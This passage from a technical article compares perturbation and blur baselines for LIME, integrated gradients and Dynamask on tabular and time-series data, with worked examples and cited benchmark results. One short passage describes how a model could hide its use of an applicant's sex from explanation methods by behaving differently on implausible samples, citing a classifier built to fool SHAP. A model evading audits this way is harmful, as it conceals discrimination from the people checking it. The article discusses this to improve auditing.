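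Standardising makes the units irrelevant, but it also makes the noise depend on the other rows in the table. Suppose that in the rent model's training data, floor area has a standard deviation of 20 square metres and distance has a standard deviation of 3 kilometres. With row-centred or mean-centred samples and no discretisation, LIME gives floor area a weight of 12 × 20 = 240 euros and distance a weight of −120. In a city where all flats are about the same size, with a standard deviation of 5 square metres, floor area gets only 60, so distance has the larger absolute weight even though the rent formula and the flat are the same.

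This can be a reasonable answer if we want to know how a typical difference between flats affects the rent, but it is misleading if we want to know the effect of an extra room. A tenant, a landlord and a bank might each have a different range of changes in mind, and we can't determine that range from the data.

### Skewed, bounded and integer columns

A standard deviation describes the spread of a symmetric column well, but a few extreme values can dominate it. If 99 people have incomes around 2,000 euros with a standard deviation of 500, and one person earns 102,000, the standard deviation of all 100 incomes is about 10,000. Gaussian noise with that standard deviation, centred on the row, gives a person who earns 2,000 euros a negative income in 42% of draws.

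Using quartiles only partly helps here. LIME's discretised sampler stays between the smallest and largest training values, so it can draw a negative income only if someone in the table has one. In the top quartile, however, the same outlier inflates the mean and standard deviation the sampler uses. The incomes drawn there average about 19,500 euros, although 24 of the 25 people in that quartile earn about 2,600 on average.

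SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Sampling* questions the assumption that features are normally distributed, and notes that a user can't choose different options for different features. One remedy is to transform a skewed column before adding noise. Noise added to the logarithm of an income multiplies the income itself, so no draw is negative. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm, about two thirds of the draws for an income of 2,000 euros lie between 1,200 and 3,300 euros.

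Noise can push a value in a bounded column past its limit, as it can with black and white pixels. The problem is often worse in a table, because many rows can have values exactly at the limit. If half the applicants have no debt, adding noise to their rows makes their debt negative half the time.

Integer columns have a similar difficulty. Noise may change a count of two children to 2.7, and a network will calculate an output for 2.7 even though the training data contained no such value. Rounding restores valid values, but it also removes weak noise. With $\sigma = 0.2$, only 1.2% of draws round to something other than 2, so nearly every baseline keeps the original value and gives the column a score of zero. With $\sigma = 1$, about 62% of draws round to a different value.

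### Categories

For a categorical column, LIME samples a category according to its frequency in the training data instead of using Gaussian noise. Every sampled value is therefore a valid category, which neither blur nor added noise guarantees. The regression uses a column that is 1 if the sampled category matches the explained row's category and 0 otherwise.

Categorical columns have no equivalent of weak noise. If 60% of applicants rent, 30% own and 10% live with family, a renter keeps their category in 60% of draws and someone living with family in only 10%. The rarer the category, the more often the sampler changes it. One could instead keep the original category with a chosen probability and redraw it otherwise, which would give every applicant the same chance of a redraw. That probability would be a second noise setting, with no natural conversion to the standard deviation of a numerical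 column.

Using valid categories protects IG less than LIME, because IG also takes gradients at points between the baseline and the input. If the baseline is an owner and the applicant is a renter, the one-hot columns for owner and renter are both 0.5 at the midpoint of IG's straight-line path. Most of the gradients therefore come from rows that belong to neither category.

### Correlated columns

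Independent noise can also produce a row in which every value is ordinary but the combination is nearly impossible. For example, gross and net salary, both standardised, might have a correlation of $\rho = 0.95$. We can compare two changes of the same size, $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$.

The difference between two standardised features has a variance of $2(1-\rho)$, and their sum has a variance of $2(1+\rho)$. Here these are 0.1 and 3.9, so the standard deviations are 0.32 and 1.97. Raising gross salary by 0.5 and lowering net salary by 0.5 changes the difference by 1, which is

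$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.1}} \approx 3.2 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

Raising both columns by 0.5 changes their sum by 1, which is only $1/\sqrt{3.9} \approx 0.5$ standard deviations. Independent noise produces both changes equally often. LIME's weighting can't correct this, because both samples are equally far from the explained row by its distance measure. In a table with just these two columns, each sample gets a weight of 0.80.

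The number of implausible rows depends on the noise level. The next table starts from a row whose two standardised salaries are equal, and shows how many noisy copies have a salary difference more than three standard deviations from the average, where both the standard deviation and the average are those of the difference in real rows. If real rows are normally distributed, 0.3% of them are that unusual.

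| Noise level, in column standard deviations | Independent noise | Noise with the data's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0% |
| 1 (LIME's level) | 50% | 0.3% |

Weak noise makes few copies implausible at this correlation. But at a correlation of 0.99, independent noise of 0.2 makes 13% of the copies implausible, and in a table with many correlated pairs, each copy has more chances to be implausible.

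The model still returns an output for such rows, but little in its training makes that output likely to be sensible. A lender could also exploit this with a model that uses an applicant's sex on realistic rows and ignores it on implausible ones. An explanation based mostly on implausible rows would then miss the model's use of sex. Hameed and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built a classifier with a bias that SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, couldn't detect.

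Independent noise can also help us distinguish between models that give similar outputs on real rows, such as models that use gross salary, net salary or the average of the two. To tell these models apart, we need to change one salary without the other. Independent noise does this, but it also tests the model where there was little training data.

### Noise with the data's covariance

The simplest way to keep realistic combinations is to give the noise the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as the training data:

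$$x' = x + \sigma L u, \qquad LL^\top = \Sigma$$

Here $u$ is a list of independent standard normal draws, and the matrix $L$ combines them. For the two salaries, the noise in gross salary is $\sigma u_1$ and the noise in net salary is $\sigma(0.95\,u_1 + 0.31\,u_2)$, so the two usually rise or fall together.

Covariance-matched noise preserves exact sums. If a table contains rent, other expenses and their total, the total still equals the sum in every noisy copy, because it always does in the training data. Independent noise breaks this equality in practically every copy. Covariance-matched noise doesn't preserve other rules, so a noisy copy may have more years in the job than years of life, or a body mass index that doesn't match the weight and height.

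The program has to estimate one correlation for each pair of columns, or 190 for 20 columns and 4,950 for 100. With few rows, many of these estimates will be poor. The method also assumes that the same covariance applies to every row. If income rises with age among workers and falls among pensioners, the overall correlation may be close to zero, and the noise will not reproduce the relationship between age and income in either group.

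For IG, linear effects still average to zero, but interactions between correlated features no longer do. An unused feature still scores zero because its gradient is zero everywhere. In a regression like LIME's, correlated samples make the effects of the two salaries harder to separate. The variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-0.95^2) \approx 10$, so the same precision takes about ten times as many samples.

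### Conditional sampling

Conditional sampling, the approach of Aas, Jullum and Løland, keeps some features of the explained row and draws the others from their distribution given the kept values. If net salary is 2 and both salaries are normally distributed, gross salary has a conditional mean of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0 and 1 for an independent draw.

Covert and colleagues argue that drawing removed features from their conditional distribution is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They classify tabular LIME as drawing them from a replacement distribution instead. LIME's roadmap on uithub lists "some form of conditional sampling" among possible improvements.

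The objection is that conditional sampling can credit a feature the model ignores. Suppose the model returns gross salary and nothing else, and both salaries are 2. If we know only net salary, the expected output is already 1.9. The Shapley values, averaged over both orders of adding the features, are then:

| How absent features are drawn | Gross salary (used) | Net salary (ignored) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
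| Independently | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditionally | 1.05 | 0.95 | 2 |

The conditional scores reflect how informative each salary is about the output, while the independent scores reflect what the model computes. The independent scores seem better here for auditing whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature, because the conditional scores would wrongly indicate that the model uses net salary.

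Removing one feature at a time can have the opposite effect. If the model adds the two salaries, its output is 4. Replacing either salary with a draw conditioned on the other lowers the expected output by only 0.1, so both look nearly irrelevant.

Conditional sampling also takes more work. With 20 features, there are about a million subsets of features that a method might keep, and each has its own conditional distribution. If the data are normally distributed, the program can compute all these distributions from one covariance matrix. Otherwise someone has to train a model of the data, and the explanation then depends on that model too.

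Conditional sampling doesn't carry over directly to a noisy IG baseline, because the baseline changes every feature at once, leaving nothing to condition on. If we keep no features fixed, conditional sampling means drawing complete rows from the data distribution. Expected gradients with training rows as baselines already does this without estimating a covariance, and the training rows contain combinations of values that actually occur.

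### Experiments with perturbations and preprocessing

The 2022 ablation study by Hameed and colleagues didn't include Gaussian noise, but it did include replacing values with random draws from the same column, which resembles LIME's default sampler. The next table gives the area by which performance fell below the floor set by shuffled labels for each type of replacement, so lower is better.

| Replacement value | Local rankings | Global rankings |
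|---|---|---|
| Median of the column | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Independent draw from the column | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Farthest valid value | 0.024 | 0.012 |

Independent draws did almost as well as the median, so breaking correlations didn't cause an obvious collapse in performance. This check is coarse, though, because a model can respond strangely to implausible rows and still beat one trained on shuffled labels. On the synthetic data, the farthest valid value pushed performance below that of the shuffled-label model within the first 15% of features.

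They also changed how ablation handles categorical features, summing the attributions of a feature's one-hot columns into one score and replacing the whole category with another valid one. This made the curves smoother, and more of the real features ranked above the added noise columns. The same change would suit a noise baseline, since a feature's one-hot columns always change together.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, used simulated tables whose features had known effects. In one experiment they trained networks on 12 features, repeated this 200 times per setting, and measured the correlation between attributions and true effects. They compared three ways to scale numerical columns (no scaling, standardising, and dividing by the largest absolute value) and four ways to encode categories.

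Attributions computed with a baseline of zeros were less accurate and less stable when the columns weren't standardised, particularly for nonlinear effects. Coding categories as integers caused the same problems. Using each column's mean as the baseline mostly fixed them, which suggests that zero was no longer a neutral value. Standardised numbers and one-hot categories gave the best results overall.

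SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the row, did badly at recovering individual effects, and its scores for categorical features correlated negatively with the true ones. It did much better in another simulation, where the task was to find the 10 of 20 features that mattered. It was nearly perfect for linear effects but weaker for categorical features. Koenen and Wright suspect that the noise varied too much for categorical columns and smoothed away their gradients.

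These results support treating categories separately and standardising before adding noise. They can't show how to handle correlation, because the simulated features were uncorrelated and didn't interact.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, pairs synthetic data with hand-built networks, so the correct attributions follow from the network itself. Some of its tabular tests cover cases where a noise baseline could fail, such as when a category changes the weight of a numerical feature or when zero is a meaningful value. Even its simplest network, a weighted sum, would reveal the cancellation of linear effects.

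## Blurring data with a real or constructed order

Some tables can be blurred because their entries have an order. If each row is a moment in time and each column is a sensor, one sensor's readings form a sequence, like the pixels in a line of a photograph. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Dynamask, a method that blurs tables of this kind.

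Dynamask adapts the masks of Fong and colleagues to time series. It looks for a mask that replaces as many readings as possible while keeping the model's prediction close to the original. The readings that the mask keeps are the explanation.

### Averaging within one variable

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, sets out Dynamask's three ways of replacing a reading. Let $x_{t,i}$ be the value of variable $i$ at time $t$, and $m_{t,i}$ its mask value, from 0 (replace) to 1 (keep). The first is a Gaussian blur, with the same weights $g$ as for images and a width $s$ that depends on the mask:

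$$\frac{\sum_{t'} x_{t',i}\;g(t-t')}{\sum_{t'} g(t-t')}, \qquad s = s_{\max}(1-m_{t,i})$$

The second fades the reading into a moving average over $h$ steps on either side:

$$m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}, \qquad \mu_{t,i} = \frac{1}{2h+1}\sum_{t'=t-h}^{t+h} x_{t',i}$$

The third does the same with an average of the current reading and the $h$ readings before it, so it uses no later readings.

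All three sums run over the time $t'$ and leave the variable $i$ fixed. Suppose a machine has a temperature sensor with one brief spike and a pressure sensor with a steady reading. If the mask replaces every reading, with $s = 1$ and $h = 1$, the result is:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Gaussian blur | 23.1 | 30.3 | 36.1 | 30.3 | 23.1 |
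| Moving average | 20 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20 |
| Past average | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Pressure (bar) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pressure after any of the three | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the ends of the row, the averages use only the readings that exist. The same matrix $W$ from the earlier formula $b = Wx$ blurs each sensor's readings separately, so no temperature enters a pressure average. Swapping the two sensors therefore changes nothing, and recording pressure in pascals only multiplies the blurred pressures by 100,000. Swapping two time steps generally changes the result, as it should, because the order of the readings is part of the data.

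### What a blur along time leaves in place

Blurring can hide the importance of the steady pressure. Suppose 2 bar is normal and the model correctly treats 5 bar as dangerous. Replacing the pressure readings with their local average leaves them at 5 bar, so the mask can replace all of them without affecting the prediction, and Dynamask does not need to mark the pressure as important. Integrated gradients (IG) with a blurred baseline would give it a score of zero. The same problem occurs inside uniform objects, but in sensor data a steady, abnormal level is often what matters most.

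Filling in missing values can make the problem worse. In the hospital data that Enguehard uses, a missing hourly measurement takes the last available value. A blood test done once a day then becomes a run of 24 equal numbers, and a narrow blur changes only the few numbers closest to a new result.

The strength of the blur also matters. Crabbé and van der Schaar compare their three replacements using $s_{\max} = 1$ and windows of 48 steps. A blur with $s = 1$ removes brief spikes, but a pattern that repeats every 24 steps keeps 97% of its contrast. For a patient with 48 hourly readings, a window of 48 steps on either side covers the whole stay from every hour. The moving average then becomes the patient's overall mean, which does not depend on the order of the readings.

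*Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) uses the same kind of average as a baseline for IG, replacing each sensor's signal with its own mean over time. With this baseline, IG assigns attribution to changes within a signal but not to its overall level.

Enguehard instead objects that local averages suit images better than time series, because a series can have long-range patterns. If a series contains a regular spike every few steps, one more spike probably adds little information. But a blur flattens that spike, and the model's output may change because it is missing. Widening the blur only flattens the spike more. His method trains a small network along with the mask to supply the replacement values, and this network could in principle fill the gap with another spike.

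One argument for blurring is that it would change the shape of a time series along the IG path. According to *TIMING* (2025), a baseline of zeros is a poor choice for time series because every reading along the path shrinks in proportion. The series keeps its shape, so the gradients never capture the effect of breaking a temporal pattern. *TIMING* instead scales down only some segments of the series. With a blurred baseline, the temperature spike would start out low and wide and end up tall and narrow.

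### Tests on time series

Enguehard reran Dynamask on one of its original test problems and got some results that differ from those published in 2021, which he attributes to problems in the original code. The data are 1,000 artificial series of 200 steps and three variables. A hidden state determines whether the label depends on the second or third variable, and the label never depends on the first. Because the relevant readings are known, the test can measure precision (the share of marked readings that matter) and recall (the share of readings that matter that are marked), each summarised over a range of thresholds.

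| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.711 | 0.763 |
| IG | 0.918 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.932 | 0.438 |
| Learned replacement | 0.885 | 0.781 |

Dynamask finds more of the relevant readings than IG or LIME but also marks more irrelevant ones. Its higher recall may be partly because its scores are close to either 0 or 1, so a reading it marks stays above almost any threshold.

The second test used MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records, and a network that predicts from 48 hours of data whether a patient will die in hospital. For each method, the test replaced the 20% of readings with the highest importance and used cross-entropy to measure how far the predictions moved. A higher cross-entropy is better.

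| Method | Test replaces readings with the patient's mean | Test replaces readings with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| IG | 0.098 | 0.127 |
| Mask that fades readings to zero | 0.116 | 0.305 |
| Learned replacement, past and future | 0.118 | 0.318 |
| Learned replacement, past only | 0.122 | 0.344 |

(One of the paper's tables appears to have two column headings swapped. The values above follow the headings that agree with its main results.)

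A simple mask that fades readings to zero did much better than Dynamask, which replaced readings with the patient's own average over time. The data are normalised, so zero is the average over all patients. Enguehard suggests that many measurements hardly vary during a stay, so replacing them with the patient's own average removes little. The zero mask also did better when the test used the patient's own average, so its success doesn't depend on a test that matches its replacement values. But the methods differ in more than their replacement values, because Dynamask fixes the area of its mask and the zero mask uses a penalty instead.

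Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, used a local average to test explanations rather than to produce them. They trained two kinds of network on four datasets of single-variable time series and computed attributions with five methods. They then replaced up to half of the readings, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and scored the attributions by the difference between the two effects on the predicted probability. One of the replacement values they tried was the average of the current and preceding readings, over a window of 10% of the series.

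This local average and plain zeros often gave the highest scores, though random Gaussian values sometimes did better. The best choice depended on the network, even for the same data. Local averages and zeros may both do well because they can be nearly the same. The series are normalised to a mean of zero, so if a signal rises and falls several times within the window, its local average is also close to zero.

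Baer and colleagues also found that the replacements with the strongest overall results often had the largest differences between classes. They suspect that classifiers associate certain replacement values with certain classes. For example, if a network classifies smooth signals as normal, smoothing a faulty signal can change its prediction, but smoothing a normal signal won't. An accurate explanation of the normal signal would then fail the test. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) follows this up on synthetic series, but uses zeros and Gaussian noise as the replacements.

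Dynamask has had mixed results in 2026. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, ranges across five data sets from 0.139 on LowVar to 0.442 on SeqComb-UV. If the important part of a LowVar series is a stretch with little variation, as the name suggests, a temporal average would barely change it, which could contribute to the low score. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) credits Dynamask's replacements with keeping the input close to its local temporal structure, but finds Dynamask and two related methods only partially reliable at recovering which variables influence which.

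### Which axes a blur can use

A blur makes sense along an axis whose positions have meaningful distances, and only along that axis:

| Data | Blur along | Do not blur across |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor log | time | sensors |
| Light spectrum with the sample's weight | wavelength | wavelength readings and weight |
| Soil core | depth | moisture, acidity and salt content |
| Town statistics | age bands | age bands and average income |

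The blur should use the actual distances, which may differ from the positions in the file. If someone took soil samples at depths of 0, 10, 20 and 100 centimetres, the last two are neighbours in the table but 80 centimetres apart. Age bands of unequal width need similar care. For hours of the day, the blur should treat 23:00 and midnight as neighbours, although they are at opposite ends of the row.

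Many tables are only partly ordered. A patient's row might contain age, sex and 24 hourly heart rates. We can blur the heart rates along time, but leaving age and sex unchanged would give both a score of zero under IG. They need a different baseline, such as values from the training data.

Columns that summarise a signal don't keep its order. Human Activity Recognition, a public data set recorded with motion sensors, comes as a table of statistics such as means, standard deviations and maxima. The original recording has a time axis, but the mean doesn't come before the standard deviation in time, and averaging the two has no clear meaning. The signal therefore has to be blurred before the statistics are computed. Otherwise, the column order is arbitrary and we have to average over permutations, as Haug and colleagues did. Columns can still have a time order if they hold the same statistic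 for successive time windows.

### Building a grid from similar columns

If a table has no order, an algorithm can construct one. Several methods turn each row into a small image so that a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, can process it. They give each column a fixed pixel and place similar columns close together. IGTD, short for image generator for tabular data, does this by swapping columns. Zhu, Brettin and colleagues (2021), in *Converting tabular data into images for deep learning with convolutional neural networks*, describe the procedure:

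1. Measure the distance between every pair of columns in the training data, and rank the pairs from most to least similar.
2. Rank all pairs of pixels by their distance on the grid.
3. Put the columns on the grid in any order, and add up the differences between the two rankings. This sum is the error.
4. Take the column that has waited longest for its turn, and find the swap with another column that lowers the error most.
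5. Make the swap if it lowers the error enough. Return to step 4 until the error stops falling or the program reaches its maximum number of steps.

For example, suppose we place four columns of a loan table on a line of four pixels, initially in the order gross salary, age, net salary, tenure. Suppose also that the pairs of columns, from most to least similar, are gross–net, age–tenure, age–net, gross–age, net–tenure and gross–tenure. On the line, three pairs of pixels are one step apart, two are two steps apart and one is three steps apart. If we give tied pairs their average rank, the pixel ranks are 2, 2, 2, 4.5, 4.5 and 6.

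The starting order has an error of 12 because it separates the columns in the two most similar pairs (gross–net and age–tenure) and puts less similar columns side by side. The search starts with gross salary. Swapping it with age or net salary would raise the error to 13 or 14, but swapping it with tenure lowers the error to 3. The new order is tenure, age, net salary, gross salary, and no further swap lowers the error.

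Zhu and colleagues arranged 2,500 genes on a 50 × 50 pixel grid in this way, and the error levelled off after about 5,000 steps. Networks trained on the images predicted how cancer cells respond to drugs slightly better than models trained on the table. The networks explained 85.6% of the variance on one data set, against 83.4% for the best table-based model, and 74.0% against 73.4% on another. The layout therefore seems to help prediction, but these results don't show whether a blurred image represents missing information.

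*DeepInsight* (Sharma, Vans and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that treats each column as a point and projects the points onto a plane with a technique such as t-SNE. It then finds the smallest rectangle around them, turns it upright and divides it into pixels. The method averages columns that land on the same pixel. For a table of 60,483 genes, Sharma and colleagues used 40,000 pixels, so many genes lost their separate values before any blur. *Novel applications of Convolutional Neural Networks in the age of Transformers* notes that such overlaps make attribution harder.

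The plane can also be mostly empty. When Zhu and colleagues applied DeepInsight to their 2,500 genes, the image had 87,849 pixels, so at least 97% of them represented no gene. Blurring this image would mix genes mainly with blank pixels unless the program excluded the blanks from the average.

### What a blur on the grid means

On an IGTD grid, a blur averages each column with similar ones, so the result depends on the definition of similarity. Zhu and colleagues use the Euclidean distance between columns in their experiments, and mention $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, as an alternative. *Image generator for tabular data based on non-Euclidean metrics for CNN-based classification* tries other distances. For standardised columns with $M$ rows, the first two give the same ranking, because

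$$\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = 2M(1-\rho_{ij})$$

Columns in their original units can be strongly correlated but far apart in Euclidean distance, as when two incomes always rise and fall together but one is in euros and the other in thousands of euros.

When columns are arranged by correlation, an IG score mainly reflects how far a value departs from those of related columns. If an applicant's standardised gross and net salaries are both 2, averaging them changes nothing, so both may receive scores near zero even when the prediction depends on them. If gross salary is 2 and net salary is −1, averaging changes both a lot. Such scores could help explain why an unusual combination of values affects the output, but they are a poor guide to why a high earner gets a loan.

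The grid also gives every column neighbours, even one that resembles no other column. Zhu and colleagues point out that a table of independent features has no relationships for an image to represent. The layout of such a table would follow chance correlations in the training data, and blurring it would be about as arbitrary as blurring the columns in their stored order.

A convolutional network trained on IGTD images uses the grid, so blurring removes the local patterns the network detects. If the model was trained on the original table instead, the grid is only part of the explanation method, and a different layout would change the explanation even though the prediction stayed the same.

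### Filling the blur matrix from correlations

We could also skip the grid and fill the matrix $W$ directly, weighting each column's neighbours based on their correlations with it. This avoids forcing thousands of relationships into two dimensions. We still have to standardise the columns first, so that the averages don't mix units.

Negative correlations are harder to handle. Suppose savings and debts have a correlation of −0.8, and an applicant has standardised savings of 2 and debts of −1.6. The two values agree, since people with high savings tend to have low debts. If savings has a weight of 1 in its own average, the blurred value depends on how we treat the −0.8:

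| Weight for debts | Sum used for rescaling | Blurred savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore negative correlations) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 (drop the sign) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 (sum of the weights) | 16.4 |
| −0.8 | 1.8 (sum of their sizes) | 1.82 |

The first rule ignores debts. The second treats low debts as if they meant low savings, and the third produces an absurd value because the weights nearly cancel. The last is the most sensible, and it gives the same blurred savings if we reverse the sign of the debts column. But it isn't an average in the usual sense, and it works only if zero means "average" in every column.

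Layout methods have a related problem. With $1-\rho$ as the distance, savings and debts, which are negatively correlated, are far apart even though each is a good predictor of the other. A distance based on the absolute value of the correlation would put them close together, but an ordinary blur would then average values with opposite meanings.

Chance correlations in small samples are another difficulty. With 100 rows and 100 unrelated columns, their average size is about 0.08. The other 99 columns would together have a weight of about 7.9, against 1 for the column's own value, so noise would dominate the baseline. Ignoring weak correlations would help, but it requires choosing a cut-off.

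Tests of either approach as an attribution baseline are hard to find, though some may exist. Zhu et al. and Sharma et al. test how well networks predict from the images. *DeepFeature* comes closer to attribution. It finds the regions of a DeepInsight image that activate a network and traces them back to genes, but it uses activation maps, which need no blurred baseline.
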